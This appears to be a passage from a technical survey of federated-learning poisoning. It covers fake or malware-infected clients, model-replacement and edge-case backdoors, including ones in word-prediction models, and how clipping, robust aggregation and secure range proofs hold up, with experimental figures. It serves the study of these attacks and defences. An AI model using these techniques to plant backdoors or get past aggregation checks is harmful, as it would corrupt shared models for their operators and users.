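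### The dispute over fake clients

The cost estimate assumes that an attacker needs real phones, but Xie, Fang and Gong would emulate them on a laptop. If the operator accepts emulated phones, the cost per device falls from $25 to almost nothing, and an attacker could afford to control 5% or more of the clients.

Shejwalkar and colleagues anticipated attacks that use fake accounts but excluded them from their analysis, because they assume that a production system already keeps fake identities out. They argue that if an attacker could run millions of fake accounts, the company should improve its checks before it uses federated learning. This is sensible advice, but their low percentages hold only for operators who have followed it.

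The number of emulated phones an attacker needs also depends on the size of the system. Matching 5% of Gboard's billion installations would take 50 million, far more than any laptop could run, but matching 5% of an app's 100,000 users would take only 5,000. Emulated phones can also offer to train around the clock, while real ones typically take part only when idle and charging, so the emulated phones' share of a round could be much larger than their share of all installations. A limit of 0.01% seems plausible for a huge app that verifies its devices, but not for a small project that anyone can join.

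Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, agree that verification could expose fake clients. They propose infecting real phones with malware instead, and point to past malware that spread widely without attracting notice. Most attacks on robust aggregation require the compromised clients to exchange information, so the attacker has to run a control server that investigators might find. In *XFED*'s attack, each infected phone works alone, using only its own data and the global models it receives.

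An attacker working alone avoids the cost of coordination but still has to get into the phones, stay there and keep the malicious code compatible with the app. Those tasks made up most of the expense in Shejwalkar and colleagues' estimate. The malware scenario makes a large attack somewhat more plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone could infect 5% of a major app's users.

### Experiments with 1% to 40%

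Mouri and colleagues tested their attack on MNIST with 100 clients, all of which took part in every round, and varied the malicious share from 1% to 30%. The attack is designed to lower overall accuracy using updates that look like ordinary variation. Damage increased with the number of attackers under most defences, but at very different rates. With 5% of clients malicious, the attack broke five defences that filter or down-weight suspicious updates, whereas earlier attacks needed 20% to do comparable damage.

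The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost when 20% of the clients were malicious. Without an attack, accuracy was 93% to 95%.

| Defence | Loss |
|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | 81 |
| SignGuard, FreqFed, Clipped-Clustering, FLAME | 79 to 81 |
| FoolsGold | 36 |
| Trimmed mean | 15 |
| Multi-Krum | 13 |
| Median | 12 |
| FLTrust | 7 |

These losses are averages over the last tenth of training, so they include late damage that a best-round score would miss. The four defences in the second row did no better than plain averaging, while the simpler median and trimmed mean kept most of the accuracy. If a filter accepts the malicious updates, the attack has the same effect as on an unprotected server.

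FoolsGold did poorly against few attackers, improved as their number grew and became worse again at the highest shares of attackers. The improvement is probably due to its method, which reduces the weight of clients whose updates resemble one another. A lone attacker's updates don't resemble any other client's, so adding attackers makes the attack easier to recognise, up to a point.

Mouri and colleagues present their results as a refutation of Shejwalkar and colleagues' view that plain averaging is safe enough in practice, but the two papers consider conditions that hardly overlap. The smallest malicious share in the MNIST experiment, 1%, is 100 times the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow for model poisoning, and 5% is 500 times as much. The MNIST set-up, in which every client participates in every round, also resembles a group of institutions more than the infected phones in the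 malware scenario. Mouri and colleagues did simulate a larger system of 50,000 clients with 500 per round, where their attack again outdid the others in most cases, but 20% of those clients were malicious. The disagreement is about how many clients an attacker can control, which neither set of experiments can settle.

Attacks on language models can do much less damage. In *FedLNS*, Li, Park and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch with 200 clients, 20 of them per round. Malicious clients replaced every word the model was supposed to predict with a random one, and otherwise trained normally. The researchers measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The table shows how much perplexity rose on Wikipedia text when the share of malicious clients went from 0% to 40%.

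| Aggregation | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 48% |
| Trimmed mean | 36% |
| Plain averaging | 28% |
| Median | 18% |
| Multi-Krum | 17% |
| FLAME | 15% |
| FedLNS (the paper's own filter) | 3% |

A 28% rise in perplexity is small given that 40% of clients trained on random words. A model that learned exactly what its data contain, 60% real text and 40% random words, would still give each correct word at least 60% of the probability it would give after training on real text alone. Its perplexity would therefore rise by at most 67% (a factor of 1/0.6). With 10% malicious clients, the limit is 11%. This kind of damage has no threshold, because random words dilute what the model learns without pushing it toward any specific wrong prediction.

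Two features of the experiment make the results less informative about real systems. Li and colleagues reported each run's best version of the model, so the results would not show damage that occurred late in training. The models were also weak even without an attack. The one trained with FedLNS had a perplexity of about 1,250, which is far too high for useful text, and an attack might do more damage to a better model.

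The number of attackers also varies a good deal from round to round. When 80 of 200 clients (40%) are malicious, a round of 20 includes eight attackers on average, but 40% of rounds include more than eight, and about one round in nine has a majority of attackers. Li and colleagues set up the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum with the true malicious share for the whole population, which an operator would not normally know. Even so, rounds often included more attackers than the two rules were set up for.

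### Where damage rises smoothly and where it jumps

The running example shows how much the shape of the curve depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose there are ten clients, every attacker sends an update of 30, and the honest updates lie between −0.4 and 0.4 and cancel out. Under plain averaging, each additional attacker moves the model by another 3.0. Under the median, up to four attackers move it by at most 0.4. Five attackers move it by about 15, because the median is then halfway between the highest honest update and 30, and six move it by the full 30.

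For ten hospitals, the damage jumps between the fourth and fifth compromised institution. Among phones, random selection makes the increase more gradual, though still steep. If 10% of the phones are compromised, a round of ten includes five or more attackers about 1.6 times in 1,000 rounds. This rises to 33 times at 20% and 150 times at 30%, so doubling the share from 10% to 20% makes these dangerous rounds 20 times as frequent. At 20%, one occurs about every 30 rounds. Honest training that removes 5% per round needs about 32 rounds to bring a displacement of 15 back below 3.0, so the model would rarely have time to recover. If the server picks 50 clients per round instead of ten, the damage rises more steeply, and the rise occurs much closer to a compromised share of 50%.

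As the share of compromised clients grows, backdoor accuracy usually rises early and then flattens, since it can't exceed 100%. With model replacement and a rare trigger, most of the rise can happen before 1% of clients are compromised. The rise comes at a higher share if honest clients hold correct examples of the target, as in the experiments of Sun and colleagues. Once the curve flattens, additional compromised clients mainly make the backdoor appear sooner and last longer. An experiment that starts at 5% or 10% may therefore show an almost flat line, which could easily give the impression that the number of attackers hardly matters.

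## Does capping the size of each update stop these attacks?

Model replacement needs an update many times longer than an honest one, and norm clipping rules that out. The server chooses a bound C and, before averaging, replaces each update Δ with:

Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖ / C)

If an update's norm ‖Δ‖ is at most C, the server leaves the update unchanged. Otherwise, it scales the update down to norm C, keeping its direction. Sun and colleagues also considered a server that ignores updates with norms above C. The two rules are equivalent against an attacker who knows C, because such an attacker never sends an update that exceeds it.

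### How far capped clients can move the model

Suppose m clients with equal weights take part in a round, and k of them are compromised. The server multiplies each update by η/m, and after clipping no update is longer than C. The malicious updates add up to a length of at most kC, which they reach only if they all point the same way. The compromised clients can therefore shift the model by at most:

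η k C / m

In the running example, with a bound of 1.0, a lone attacker who sends 30 moves the model from 2.0 to 2.1 instead of 5.0. Even if all ten clients were compromised, they could move it by only 1.0 in one round.

A repeated attacker can add another 0.1 in every round, so the outcome depends on how fast honest training removes the displacement. If honest training removes a fraction r of it per round, the displacement levels off at ηkC/(mr). With one malicious client in every round, it then stays below 3.0 only if C is below 30r. That limit is 1.5 if honest training removes 5% per round, 0.3 if it removes 1%, and 0.03 if it removes 0.1%. Late in training, honest updates in the example are about 0.1 long, so a cap of 1.5 or 0.3 would not affect them. A cap of 0.03 would shorten every honest update by 70%, which would also slow the removal of the displacement.

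All of this assumes equal weights. In a weighted average, the attackers' share of the total weight replaces k/m. If one of ten clients claims nine times as much data as each of the others, it holds half the weight and can move the model by 0.5 per round, as much as five clients could under equal weights. A server that clips updates must therefore also cap the weights or ignore the claimed counts. Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, call weighting by data size unsafe without further precautions and use an unweighted average, as Dao and colleagues do.

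### Early tests of clipping and noise

Sun and colleagues tested clipping on their handwritten-digit data, with one attacker among the 30 clients in every round. They used bounds of 3, 5 and 10, so the attacker could shift the shared model by at most 0.1, 0.17 and 0.33 per round. A bound of 3, only a little above the size of most honest updates, stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy.

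A bound of 5 did not stop the backdoor on its own. Sun and colleagues then added a small amount of Gaussian noise, random numbers drawn from a bell curve, to every parameter. This weakened the backdoor further without much harm to ordinary accuracy. The paper gives 0.025 as the variance of the noise in its text but as the standard deviation in its plot label. The difference matters to anyone copying the setting, because a variance of 0.025 would mean a standard deviation of 0.16, about six times as much noise.

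In the one-parameter example, noise wouldn't help, because it would average out to zero and only scatter the model around the point where the attacker had pushed it. It may help in a real network because a backdoor there probably depends on many small changes working together, which noise can disrupt. Honest clients relearn the ordinary task in every round, but they have no reason to restore the backdoor.

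Clipping updates and then adding noise is also the standard way to provide participant-level differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that no single participant has much influence on the finished model. A meaningful guarantee usually requires more noise than Sun and colleagues added. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this kind of training on the Reddit word-prediction task with 1,000 users per round. A single-round attack still worked for some trigger sentences when the attacker controlled at least 50 of those users (5%).

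With the bound of 15 used in the noise tests, 50 attackers could shift the model by up to 0.75 if the server applied the full average. Without its scaling factor of 80, the "pasta from Astoria" backdoor needed a change of about 0.67 to produce "delicious", which would fit within that limit, and 1.12 to produce "palatable", which would not. This is only a rough comparison between separate experiments, but it is consistent with the test result that five of the ten backdoors exceeded the bound.

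Lower bounds and stronger noise stopped the attack but greatly reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary text, so Bagdasaryan and colleagues conclude that differential privacy reduces the attack's effectiveness only at the expense of the main task. They also call it a realistic threat for 5% of participants to be attackers, which is harder to accept. One attacker in the round was enough without a cap, but to expect 50 in a round of 1,000, someone would have to control about 4,200 of the 83,293 Reddit users.

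### One client, one round or every round

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021, revised 2023) provides the most useful evidence because it tests single-shot and continuous attacks on the same tasks. The tasks were recognising handwritten digits from 3,383 writers, with 30 clients per round, and CIFAR-10, with 40 of 100 clients per round. On CIFAR-10 the server moved the model only 40% of the way to the average, so a client capped at C could shift it by at most C/100 per round.

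For each task they chose a common target, which they call "prototypical", and a rare one, which they call "tail" because rare inputs lie in the tail of the data's distribution. The common targets were ordinary sevens, which the attacker wanted the model to read as ones, and green cars, which the attacker wanted it to label as birds. The rare targets were sevens from old Swedish church records, mostly written with a bar through the middle, and Southwest Airlines planes, which the attacker wanted it to label as trucks.

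Without a cap, one client could plant the common backdoors in a single round by scaling its update by 30 on the digits and by 100 on CIFAR-10. Caps of 4.0 and 5.0 prevented this. Lycklama and colleagues tried three attack strategies designed to work within the cap, which the attacker knew, and all three failed.

Without a cap, the same single client attacking in every round kept the common backdoors above 95% accuracy on the digits and above 80% on CIFAR-10. Bounds of 1.0 for the digits and 5.0 for CIFAR-10 stopped these attacks with hardly any loss of ordinary accuracy. Looser bounds of 10 and 30, respectively, let the backdoors in, while tighter ones of 0.1 and 1.0 slowed honest training, so the right bound depends on the model.

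A fixed bound also becomes looser over time, because honest updates shrink as the model converges. Lycklama and colleagues therefore set the bound in each round to 1.5 times the median length of the clients' updates. The resulting bounds ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 on the digits and from 1.96 to 2.81 on CIFAR-10. The clients report their own lengths, but a minority reporting false lengths can't move the median far. The table shows how well the backdoors worked under this bound.

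| Target | One client in one round | One client in every round |
|---|---|---|
| Common | fails | accuracy stays below 10% |
| Rare | fails | accuracy reaches 50% after 75 rounds on the digits and 500 on CIFAR-10 |

The cap determined whether a single-round attack worked on rare targets. Without it, the rare digit backdoor lasted at least 200 rounds after one attack, while the common backdoors almost disappeared within a few rounds. With the cap, an attacker who kept attacking over many rounds could still plant the rare backdoors, but more slowly.

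An attacker can add an artificial pixel pattern to an ordinary image, turning it into one that no honest client has, instead of finding a naturally rare input. When Lycklama and colleagues did this to the common targets, backdoor accuracy under the cap rose by more than 85 points on the digits and more than 25 on CIFAR-10. But someone must then add the pattern to every image that is meant to trigger the backdoor.

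Common targets also became vulnerable when more clients attacked. On the digits, two attackers among the 30 clients achieved almost nothing, but eight pushed backdoor accuracy above 50%. On CIFAR-10, two attackers among 40 clients achieved little, but 20 pushed it above 50%. Data poisoning reached at least 60% of the backdoor accuracy of model poisoning in these tests, so an attacker gains much less by breaking into the training software under a tight cap than on an unprotected server.

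Untargeted attacks were easier to stop than backdoors. Under a tight bound, 500 rounds of untargeted attacks lowered accuracy by less than 6%. These attacks became effective only when the bound was about 30 times the median update size, whereas backdoors already succeeded at 15 times. Similarly, in a 5,000-round test by Shejwalkar and colleagues, clipping kept the drop in accuracy below 5%.

Lycklama and colleagues consider continuous attacks on rare targets unlikely in practice, because an attacker would need to control more than 1% of the clients to keep taking part. This is reasonable for phones, since with 30 clients per round, controlling 1% would put a malicious client in only 26% of rounds. The argument doesn't apply to a group of hospitals, where a compromised member takes part in every round. With ten equally weighted hospitals, that member also has three times the weight of the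 single attacker in the digit experiment.

### Why rare targets survive a cap

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the rare targets that Lycklama and colleagues used. It calls attacks on such targets edge-case backdoors, where an edge case is an input with a small but nonzero probability under the data distribution. Honest clients seldom hold such inputs, so r in the running example is close to zero, and the displacement builds up even under a very tight cap.

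Rare targets may also need a smaller change to the model in the first place. Wang and colleagues show this with a short piece of algebra about one layer of a network. Let x be the layer's input when the network processes a backdoor example, and x′ its input for an ordinary example. The attacker wants a change Δ in the layer's weights that shifts the output for x by some amount v and leaves the output for x′ alone:

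Δx = v and Δx′ = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives Δ(x − x′) = v, so the change must have a size of at least:

‖Δ‖ ≥ ‖v‖ / ‖x − x′‖

The weights have to change a lot if the backdoor example looks much like an ordinary one to the network, because x − x′ is then short. A smaller change may be enough if the two look very different. This fits the finding that a cap can stop a backdoor on ordinary sevens but not one on sevens with a bar.

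They also prove an upper limit. Suppose an attacker could fool the network by changing each of n inputs by at most ε. Under certain conditions there is then a backdoor for those inputs that changes the layer's weights by no more than:

ε √n / ρ

ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of the layer's inputs, and it measures how distinct the examples are at that layer. A network that is easy to fool with small changes to its inputs is therefore also easy to backdoor with small changes to its weights. Making every backdoor too large for the cap would require a network that small input changes can't fool, and Wang and colleagues call building one a major open problem. Their proof covers fully connected networks and shows only that such a backdoor exists, not how many capped rounds an attacker would need to plant it.

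In their experiments, an attacker took part in every tenth round. Even plain data poisoning, with no scaling, succeeded against clipping, and they suggest that the attacker was slowly injecting part of the backdoor each time. In a separate test of attack frequency, not of clipping, attackers took part as rarely as once in 100 rounds. The backdoor took longer to appear, but it still did if training went on long enough.

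The attack weakened when honest clients held some of the rare images with correct labels. It was still fairly strong when they held half, and weaker when they held 90%. This helps reconcile the results with those of Sun and colleagues, whose honest clients had correctly labelled examples of the target.

Adding noise did defend against the edge-case backdoor, but more noise also made the model less accurate on CIFAR-10 in general, on airplanes in particular, and most of all on correctly labelled Southwest planes. Users with unusual data would lose the most accuracy. Lycklama and colleagues see a basic conflict here, because a model must memorise rare examples to handle them correctly, and the same ability lets it memorise a backdoor.

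### How many rounds does a capped attacker need?

Sun and colleagues had suspected that an attacker who expects to return could make better use of a capped update. Wen and colleagues built such an attack, in which the attacker simulates several rounds of honest training and chooses an update whose effect should last through them, rather than the one that works best immediately.

They tested it with ten clients per round and a cap on every update. One malicious client took part in 50 or 100 of the first 500 rounds, chosen at random. In the tests with 100 attacked rounds, only 100 of the 5,000 updates in that period were malicious. The table compares their attack with that of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, scaled to fit the cap. It gives the backdoor accuracy after the last attack, in percent, averaged over five runs.

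| Task | Attacked rounds | Earlier attack | Planned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, data unevenly divided | 100 | 47.6 | 73.8 |
| CIFAR-10, data evenly divided | 100 | 59.4 | 80.6 |
| Reddit word prediction | 50 | 11.0 | 31.3 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 100 | 26.9 | 29.9 |

Planning ahead helped the attacker a great deal on three of the four tasks and very little on the fourth. This weakens the argument that an attacker whose updates are capped must be present almost all the time. Wen and colleagues conclude that operators should keep capping updates but add other defences.

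Sending 100 malicious updates can still require control of many more than 100 clients. If the server picks ten clients at random each round, an attacker has to control about 2% of all clients to appear in 20% of rounds, or about 1% to appear in 10%. For an app with a billion users, 1% of clients would be ten million phones.

All the backdoors in these tests also used artificial patterns or rare phrases. Lycklama and colleagues tested the planned attack as one of three strategies, and a suitable cap stopped it on common targets even when the attacker took part in every round. The two papers therefore agree about which targets are vulnerable.

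### Recent tests and real systems

A light cap may do little against unscaled updates, as a test from November 2026 shows. In *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) simulated 100 clients, four of them malicious, with ten selected at random per round. The attack lasted 200 rounds, so the server received about 80 malicious updates. The attackers trained on images with a small pattern of bars in one corner and did not scale their updates. The server clipped every update and added noise.

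| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.0% | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 71.5% |

The settings chosen for CIFAR-10 lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one point. The attackers' updates were probably not much longer than honest ones, so clipping removed little from them. The result also fits those of Lycklama and colleagues, because a pattern in the corner of an image is a rare input.

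In another version of the attack, each malicious client used only one piece of the pattern. On Fashion-MNIST, this version had a 2.2% success rate under clipping and noise. But it often failed even without a defence, so clipping may have done little to lower the success rate.

It is hard to tell how many operators use clipping. Wen and colleagues describe it as widely adopted in industrial systems and cite papers on three of them, but Chen and colleagues' survey lists no protection against malicious updates for most platforms. A platform that offers clipping may also leave it off by default.

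### Capping updates the server cannot see

Secure aggregation hides individual updates, so the server can't measure or clip them. It could ask clients to clip their own updates, but a malicious client would ignore the request. Lycklama and colleagues solve this by having each client prove that its hidden update is within the size limit.

In ordinary secure aggregation, a client adds a random mask to each parameter of its update, and the server learns only the sum of all the masks. Lycklama and colleagues put the parameter and its mask into exponents instead. For a parameter w with mask r, the client sends two numbers:

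g^w · h^r and g^r

The values g and h are public, and the calculation takes place in a mathematical group where finding the exponent from a result is normally infeasible. The pair is a commitment, which means the server can't read w and the client can't change it later. When the server multiplies the first numbers from all clients, their exponents add up. The server knows the sum of the masks, so it can remove the h part, leaving g raised to the sum of the updates. That sum is small enough for the server to recover. The server uses the second numbers to check that the clients used consistent masks.

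Each client also sends a zero-knowledge range proof, which shows that a hidden number lies within a given range without revealing anything else about it. If a client in the running example commits to an update of 30 under a bound of 1.0, it can't produce a valid proof. The server then discards the update and flags the client. Honest clients shorten their updates before committing to them.

For a model with many parameters, the client can prove either that each parameter in its update stays within a limit or that the update's total length is less than a limit C. To prove the second, the client must commit to the square of every parameter and prove that the squares add up to less than C². It must also give a range proof for each parameter, because the arithmetic wraps around at a very large number, and a malicious client could otherwise choose an enormous value whose square wraps around to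 a small one.

These proofs take a lot of computing time and bandwidth. In the 2023 version of the paper, a client took 157 seconds on a fast machine and 514 on a slow one to prove the total length of an update with 262,000 parameters. The client had to upload 75 MB, 72 times the size of the unprotected update, and the server needed about 20 seconds to process each client's submission.

When the limit applies to individual parameters, the server can check a random sample of them. It waits until the commitments have arrived, then picks the parameters and asks for proofs of those alone. If at least 0.5% of the parameters in a malicious update break the limit, the chance that n random checks all miss them is about 0.995^n. Roughly 3,700 checks bring this down to one in 100 million, and the number hardly grows with the size of the model. Sampling cut the client's computing time from 154 seconds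 to nine but didn't shrink the upload. Limits on individual parameters also stopped the common backdoors in tests. Sampling doesn't work for a limit on the update's total length, because a single unchecked parameter could wrap around and hide an arbitrary update.

The next table gives the resources needed to train a CIFAR-10 model with 273,000 parameters on 48 clients. Lycklama and colleagues extrapolated the figures in the second row.

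| Method | Accuracy | Time per round | Upload compared with secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation, no cap | 86% | 21 s | 1× |
| Total length, full proofs | 85% | 2,250 s | 36× |
| Total length, compressed updates | 82% | 208 s | 5× |
| Individual parameters, spot checks | 85% | 131 s | 24× |

Checking updates adds proportionally less time when training itself is slow. For a text model with 818,000 parameters, spot checks increased the time per round by only 26%, from 881 to 1,114 seconds. Full proofs would be a problem for much larger models, because the time and data they require grow in proportion to the number of parameters. At the 2023 rates, a client training a billion parameters would need about a week to prove the total length of one update and would upload roughly 290 GB. Newer proof systems may be faster, and clients that train only a small part of a large model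 would have far less to prove.

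## Do robust averages and checks across rounds hold when several clients attack?

A cap on update size limits how far each client can pull the average, but every malicious update is still included. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that ignores or gives less weight to updates far from the rest. Such a rule can stop a lone attacker completely, but it is less effective against several attackers who act together or attack repeatedly.

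### Four replacements for the average

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately. The trimmed mean drops the k highest and k lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest, where k is the number of attackers the server allows for.

Krum and the geometric median treat each update as a point in space. If m clients take part in the round, Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its m − k − 2 nearest neighbours and uses the update with the smallest total. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, and it need not be one of them.

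| Rule | Attackers tolerated per round | Out of ten clients |
|---|---|---|
| Median | fewer than m/2 | 4 |
| Trimmed mean | k, which must be less than m/2 | at most 4 |
| Krum | fewer than (m − 2)/2 | 3 |
| Geometric median | fewer than m/2 | 4 |

*FLDetector* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) gives Krum's limit as (m − 2)/2 rounded down, which would be four malicious clients out of ten. The original proof by Blanchard and colleagues requires m to be greater than 2k + 2, which allows only three. The two versions agree when m is odd.

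In the running example, nine clients return 2.0 and one returns 32. The average is 5.0, but the median is still 2.0. If six of the ten clients collude, they control the median and don't need to scale their updates. If each returns 5.0, both middle values are 5.0, and the attack succeeds with updates of 3.0 instead of 30.

The trimmed mean can fail with far fewer attackers if the server sets k too low. Suppose k is 1 and two attackers each return 26. The server drops one 26 and one 2.0, then averages the other 26 with the seven remaining values of 2.0, which again gives 5.0.

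Krum carries a particular risk because it adopts a single client's update unchanged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that an attacker can build a backdoored model that Krum selects. That model then becomes the global model, so the attacker doesn't need to scale the update, and no honest updates dilute it.

### Varied data weakens the guarantees

Tolerating four attackers means only that they can't move the result arbitrarily far from the honest updates. How far they can move it depends on how much the honest clients' updates differ.

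Suppose five hospitals return a value of 1.0 and five others return 3.0, each returning the value that best fits its data. The median is 2.0. An attacker then takes over one of the hospitals that returned 1.0 and makes it return 3.0. Six of the ten values are now 3.0, so the median rises to 3.0. This one client has moved the model a third of the way to the attacker's target, using a value that five honest hospitals also returned. Under plain averaging, the same change would have moved the model only from 2.0 to 2.2.

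Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, use a definition of robustness that makes this dependence explicit. Let R be the rule's result, h the average of the honest updates and V their variance, meaning their average squared distance from h. The rule is robust if:

‖R − h‖² ≤ κV

The constant κ depends on the rule and on the number of attackers it allows for. If all honest updates are identical, V is zero and the attackers have no effect. For good rules, κ is roughly proportional to k/m, the share of attackers the rule is set up to tolerate. The error that remains after many rounds of training is then at most proportional to:

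(k/m) · (σ²/s + ζ²)

Here σ² measures the random noise in one training step, s is the number of steps each client takes per round, and ζ² measures how much the clients' data differ. Longer local training averages out the noise, and in tests by Allouah and colleagues it made the model more accurate under the stronger attacks. But neither longer local training nor more rounds reduces ζ².

Some of these rules can fail even when nobody attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier on data in which half the images showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and so on. Each of 16 machines computed its update from one image at a time. Most updates therefore came from the two most common digits, and models trained with the median, the geometric median or Krum learned only those. Their accuracy stopped at 75%, the two digits' share of the data. The trimmed mean did not have this problem.

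Dao and colleagues measured how much accuracy these defenses lose when no client attacks, using handwritten characters from 3,550 writers (FEMNIST), with one client per writer. Plain averaging reached an accuracy of 74.8%, the trimmed mean 70.8%, the geometric median 68.9%, Krum 68.2% and the median only 54.1%. Norm clipping lowered accuracy by just 1.5 points. Clients with unusual data would probably lose the most accuracy.

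### A limit per round is not a limit on the population

When the server selects clients at random, a round can include more attackers than the aggregation rule tolerates, even if attackers are a small minority overall. If the server selects only one client per round, any attacker it picks controls that round, whatever the rule.

Allouah and colleagues calculated how many clients the server should select to avoid this. Let ε be the compromised share of the population, T the number of rounds and q the acceptable chance that any round goes wrong. It is enough to select two more clients than the following fraction, rounded up:

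ln(4T/q) / D, where D = −½ ln(4ε(1 − ε))

For 500 rounds and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives these numbers:

| Compromised share of the population | Clients needed per round |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10 |
| 5% | 17 |
| 10% | 26 |
| 20% | 57 |
| 30% | 143 |
| 40% | about 600 |

If the required number of clients exceeds the population, the server has to select everyone. Otherwise population size doesn't matter, and the requirement grows only slowly with the number of rounds. Rounds of ten clients, as in the running example and much of the research, are large enough only when about 1% of clients are compromised. The formula is conservative, though. In an experiment with 30 malicious clients out of 150, it requires 57 clients per round, but training failed only when the server selected fewer than 30.

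The server also has to set k high enough for the largest number of attackers likely to appear in a round. In another experiment, 15 of 150 clients were malicious and the server selected 26 per round, so a round included 2.6 attackers on average. Allouah and colleagues set k to 11. With that setting, a trimmed mean drops 22 of the 26 values of each parameter and keeps four. In the error formula above, k/m is then 42%, although only 10% of clients are malicious.

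### The same rules against single-shot and repeated attacks

Dao and colleagues tested single-shot and repeated attacks against the same rules, with 10% of clients compromised. The attackers planted a backdoor triggered by a fixed pattern of pixels. The repeated attack lasted 300 rounds and used unscaled updates, while in the single-shot attack all compromised clients sent scaled updates in one round. The table gives the backdoor's average success rate, in percent, over the last 30 rounds of the attack period.

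| Rule | CIFAR-10, repeated | CIFAR-10, single-shot | FEMNIST, repeated | FEMNIST, single-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2 | 99.4 | 65.2 | 87.6 |
| Median | 59.5 | 49.8 | 26.4 | 0.7 |
| Geometric median | 81.0 | 23.3 | 99.4 | 0.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 0.8 | 85.6 | 0.5 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 75.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| FoolsGold | 86.5 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 100.0 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 0.0 | 66.9 | 0.5 |
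| Robust Learning Rate | 11.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The trimmed mean and the geometric median stopped the scaled attack much better than the repeated one. On CIFAR-10, rounds with too many attackers can't explain this difference. A round of ten clients included one attacker on average, and the expected number of rounds with five or more attackers is only 0.2 out of 300.

Dao and colleagues explain that the unscaled malicious updates differed only subtly from honest ones. A rule that discards outliers may then remove unusual honest updates and keep the malicious ones, which could be why the repeated backdoor worked better under the trimmed mean than under plain averaging.

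Krum shows the opposite pattern on CIFAR-10. Dao and colleagues say that the scaled updates were far from the honest ones but close to each other, so Krum treated them as the consensus. This failure depends on having several attackers, because a lone client's hugely scaled update would have no close neighbours and Krum should reject it. The experiment had ten attackers, enough to fill an ordinary round of ten, and in such a round no rule could select an honest update.

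Robust Learning Rate, which reverses the change to a parameter when too few clients agree on its direction, did well in all four columns. But its accuracy on FEMNIST without an attack was only 27.9%, too low to be useful.

The distributed backdoor, in which each attacker plants one piece of the trigger, gave mixed results. Xie and colleagues reported that it got past both the geometric median and FoolsGold, which reduces the weight of clients whose updates resemble each other. In Dao and colleagues' repeated attack on CIFAR-10, it succeeded 37.8% of the time under plain averaging, 61.6% under the geometric median and 22.6% under FoolsGold. On FEMNIST it failed even under plain averaging, so that test cannot show whether the defences work.

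Dao and colleagues also conclude that no robust rule reliably stops triggers that the attacker optimises during training. One such trigger succeeded 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 under every rule in the table except Robust Learning Rate. However, it already worked on up to 60% of test images before the attackers had sent any malicious updates, so no aggregation rule could have prevented that part of its success.

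### Averaging each client over time

A small push in the same direction every round can hide among honest updates, as described earlier, because a rule that looks at one round can't tell bias from noise. Karimireddy and colleagues reduce the noise with momentum. Each client keeps a running average M of its updates and sends that to the server instead of its latest update Δ:

new M = (1 − β)Δ + β · old M

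With β = 0.9, this averages over roughly the last ten rounds, and with β = 0.99 over the last hundred. Suppose honest updates in the running example vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, while an attacker sends 0.3 every time. The attacker's update looks ordinary in any single round. With β = 0.99, the standard deviation of the honest averages falls to about 0.02, but the attacker's average approaches 0.3 and stands out.

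The server still needs a rule to limit what stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues propose centred clipping, which starts from the previous round's result v and computes:

new v = v + (1/m) · Σ (M_i − v) · min(1, τ/‖M_i − v‖)

Norm clipping limits the length of an update, while centred clipping caps its distance from v at τ. Because momentum makes honest clients agree more closely, the server can choose a small τ. In the example, a τ of 0.1 would leave nearly all honest averages unchanged and let one attacker shift the model by only about 0.01 per round. If honest training removes 5% of the displacement per round, the displacement levels off at about 0.2, compared with 2.0 under the earlier cap of 1.0.

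The combination has a proof that its error shrinks towards zero as training continues, while rules without memory can leave a permanent error. The proof for centred clipping covers at most 10% malicious clients, and its constants are very loose. The method did better in practice. On CIFAR-10, with five of 25 machines malicious (20%), it came close to the accuracy of training without attackers, even against the small hidden shifts of Baruch and colleagues. But *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) later showed that attackers can redesign such attacks to get around centred clipping.

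### When attackers change or appear once

The momentum defense assumes that the same clients are malicious throughout. With β = 0.99, an update still has 37% of its initial weight in the client's average after 100 rounds, so a client keeps sending partly malicious averages after the attacker releases it. If the attacker moves from client to client, the contaminated averages can outnumber the clean ones even though the attacker never controls a majority of clients at once.

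*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* tests the trimmed mean with momentum on MNIST, using 17 machines, eight of them malicious. A new random set of eight became malicious at fixed intervals. With momentum β = 0.99, training failed when the set changed every 100 rounds. With β = 0.9, it still worked when the set changed every 20 rounds, but the shorter memory averages out less noise.

The paper's own method, DynaBRO, reduces noise within each round instead. The server draws a random number J, which is 1 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time, and so on. Each machine computes 2^J gradients (the slopes that tell it how to change the model) on fresh data. It reports the first one, the average of the first half and the average of all of them. The server applies a robust rule to each of the three sets of reports and combines the results:

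g = g_first + 2^J · (g_all − g_half)

Large values of J give the server accurate gradients that make it hard for attackers to hide, and they are rare enough to keep the average amount of computation low. Because each round is handled separately, it does no harm if the attackers change between rounds. The theory also allows for changes in the middle of a round, in up to about √T of T rounds, which is on the order of 100 rounds out of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

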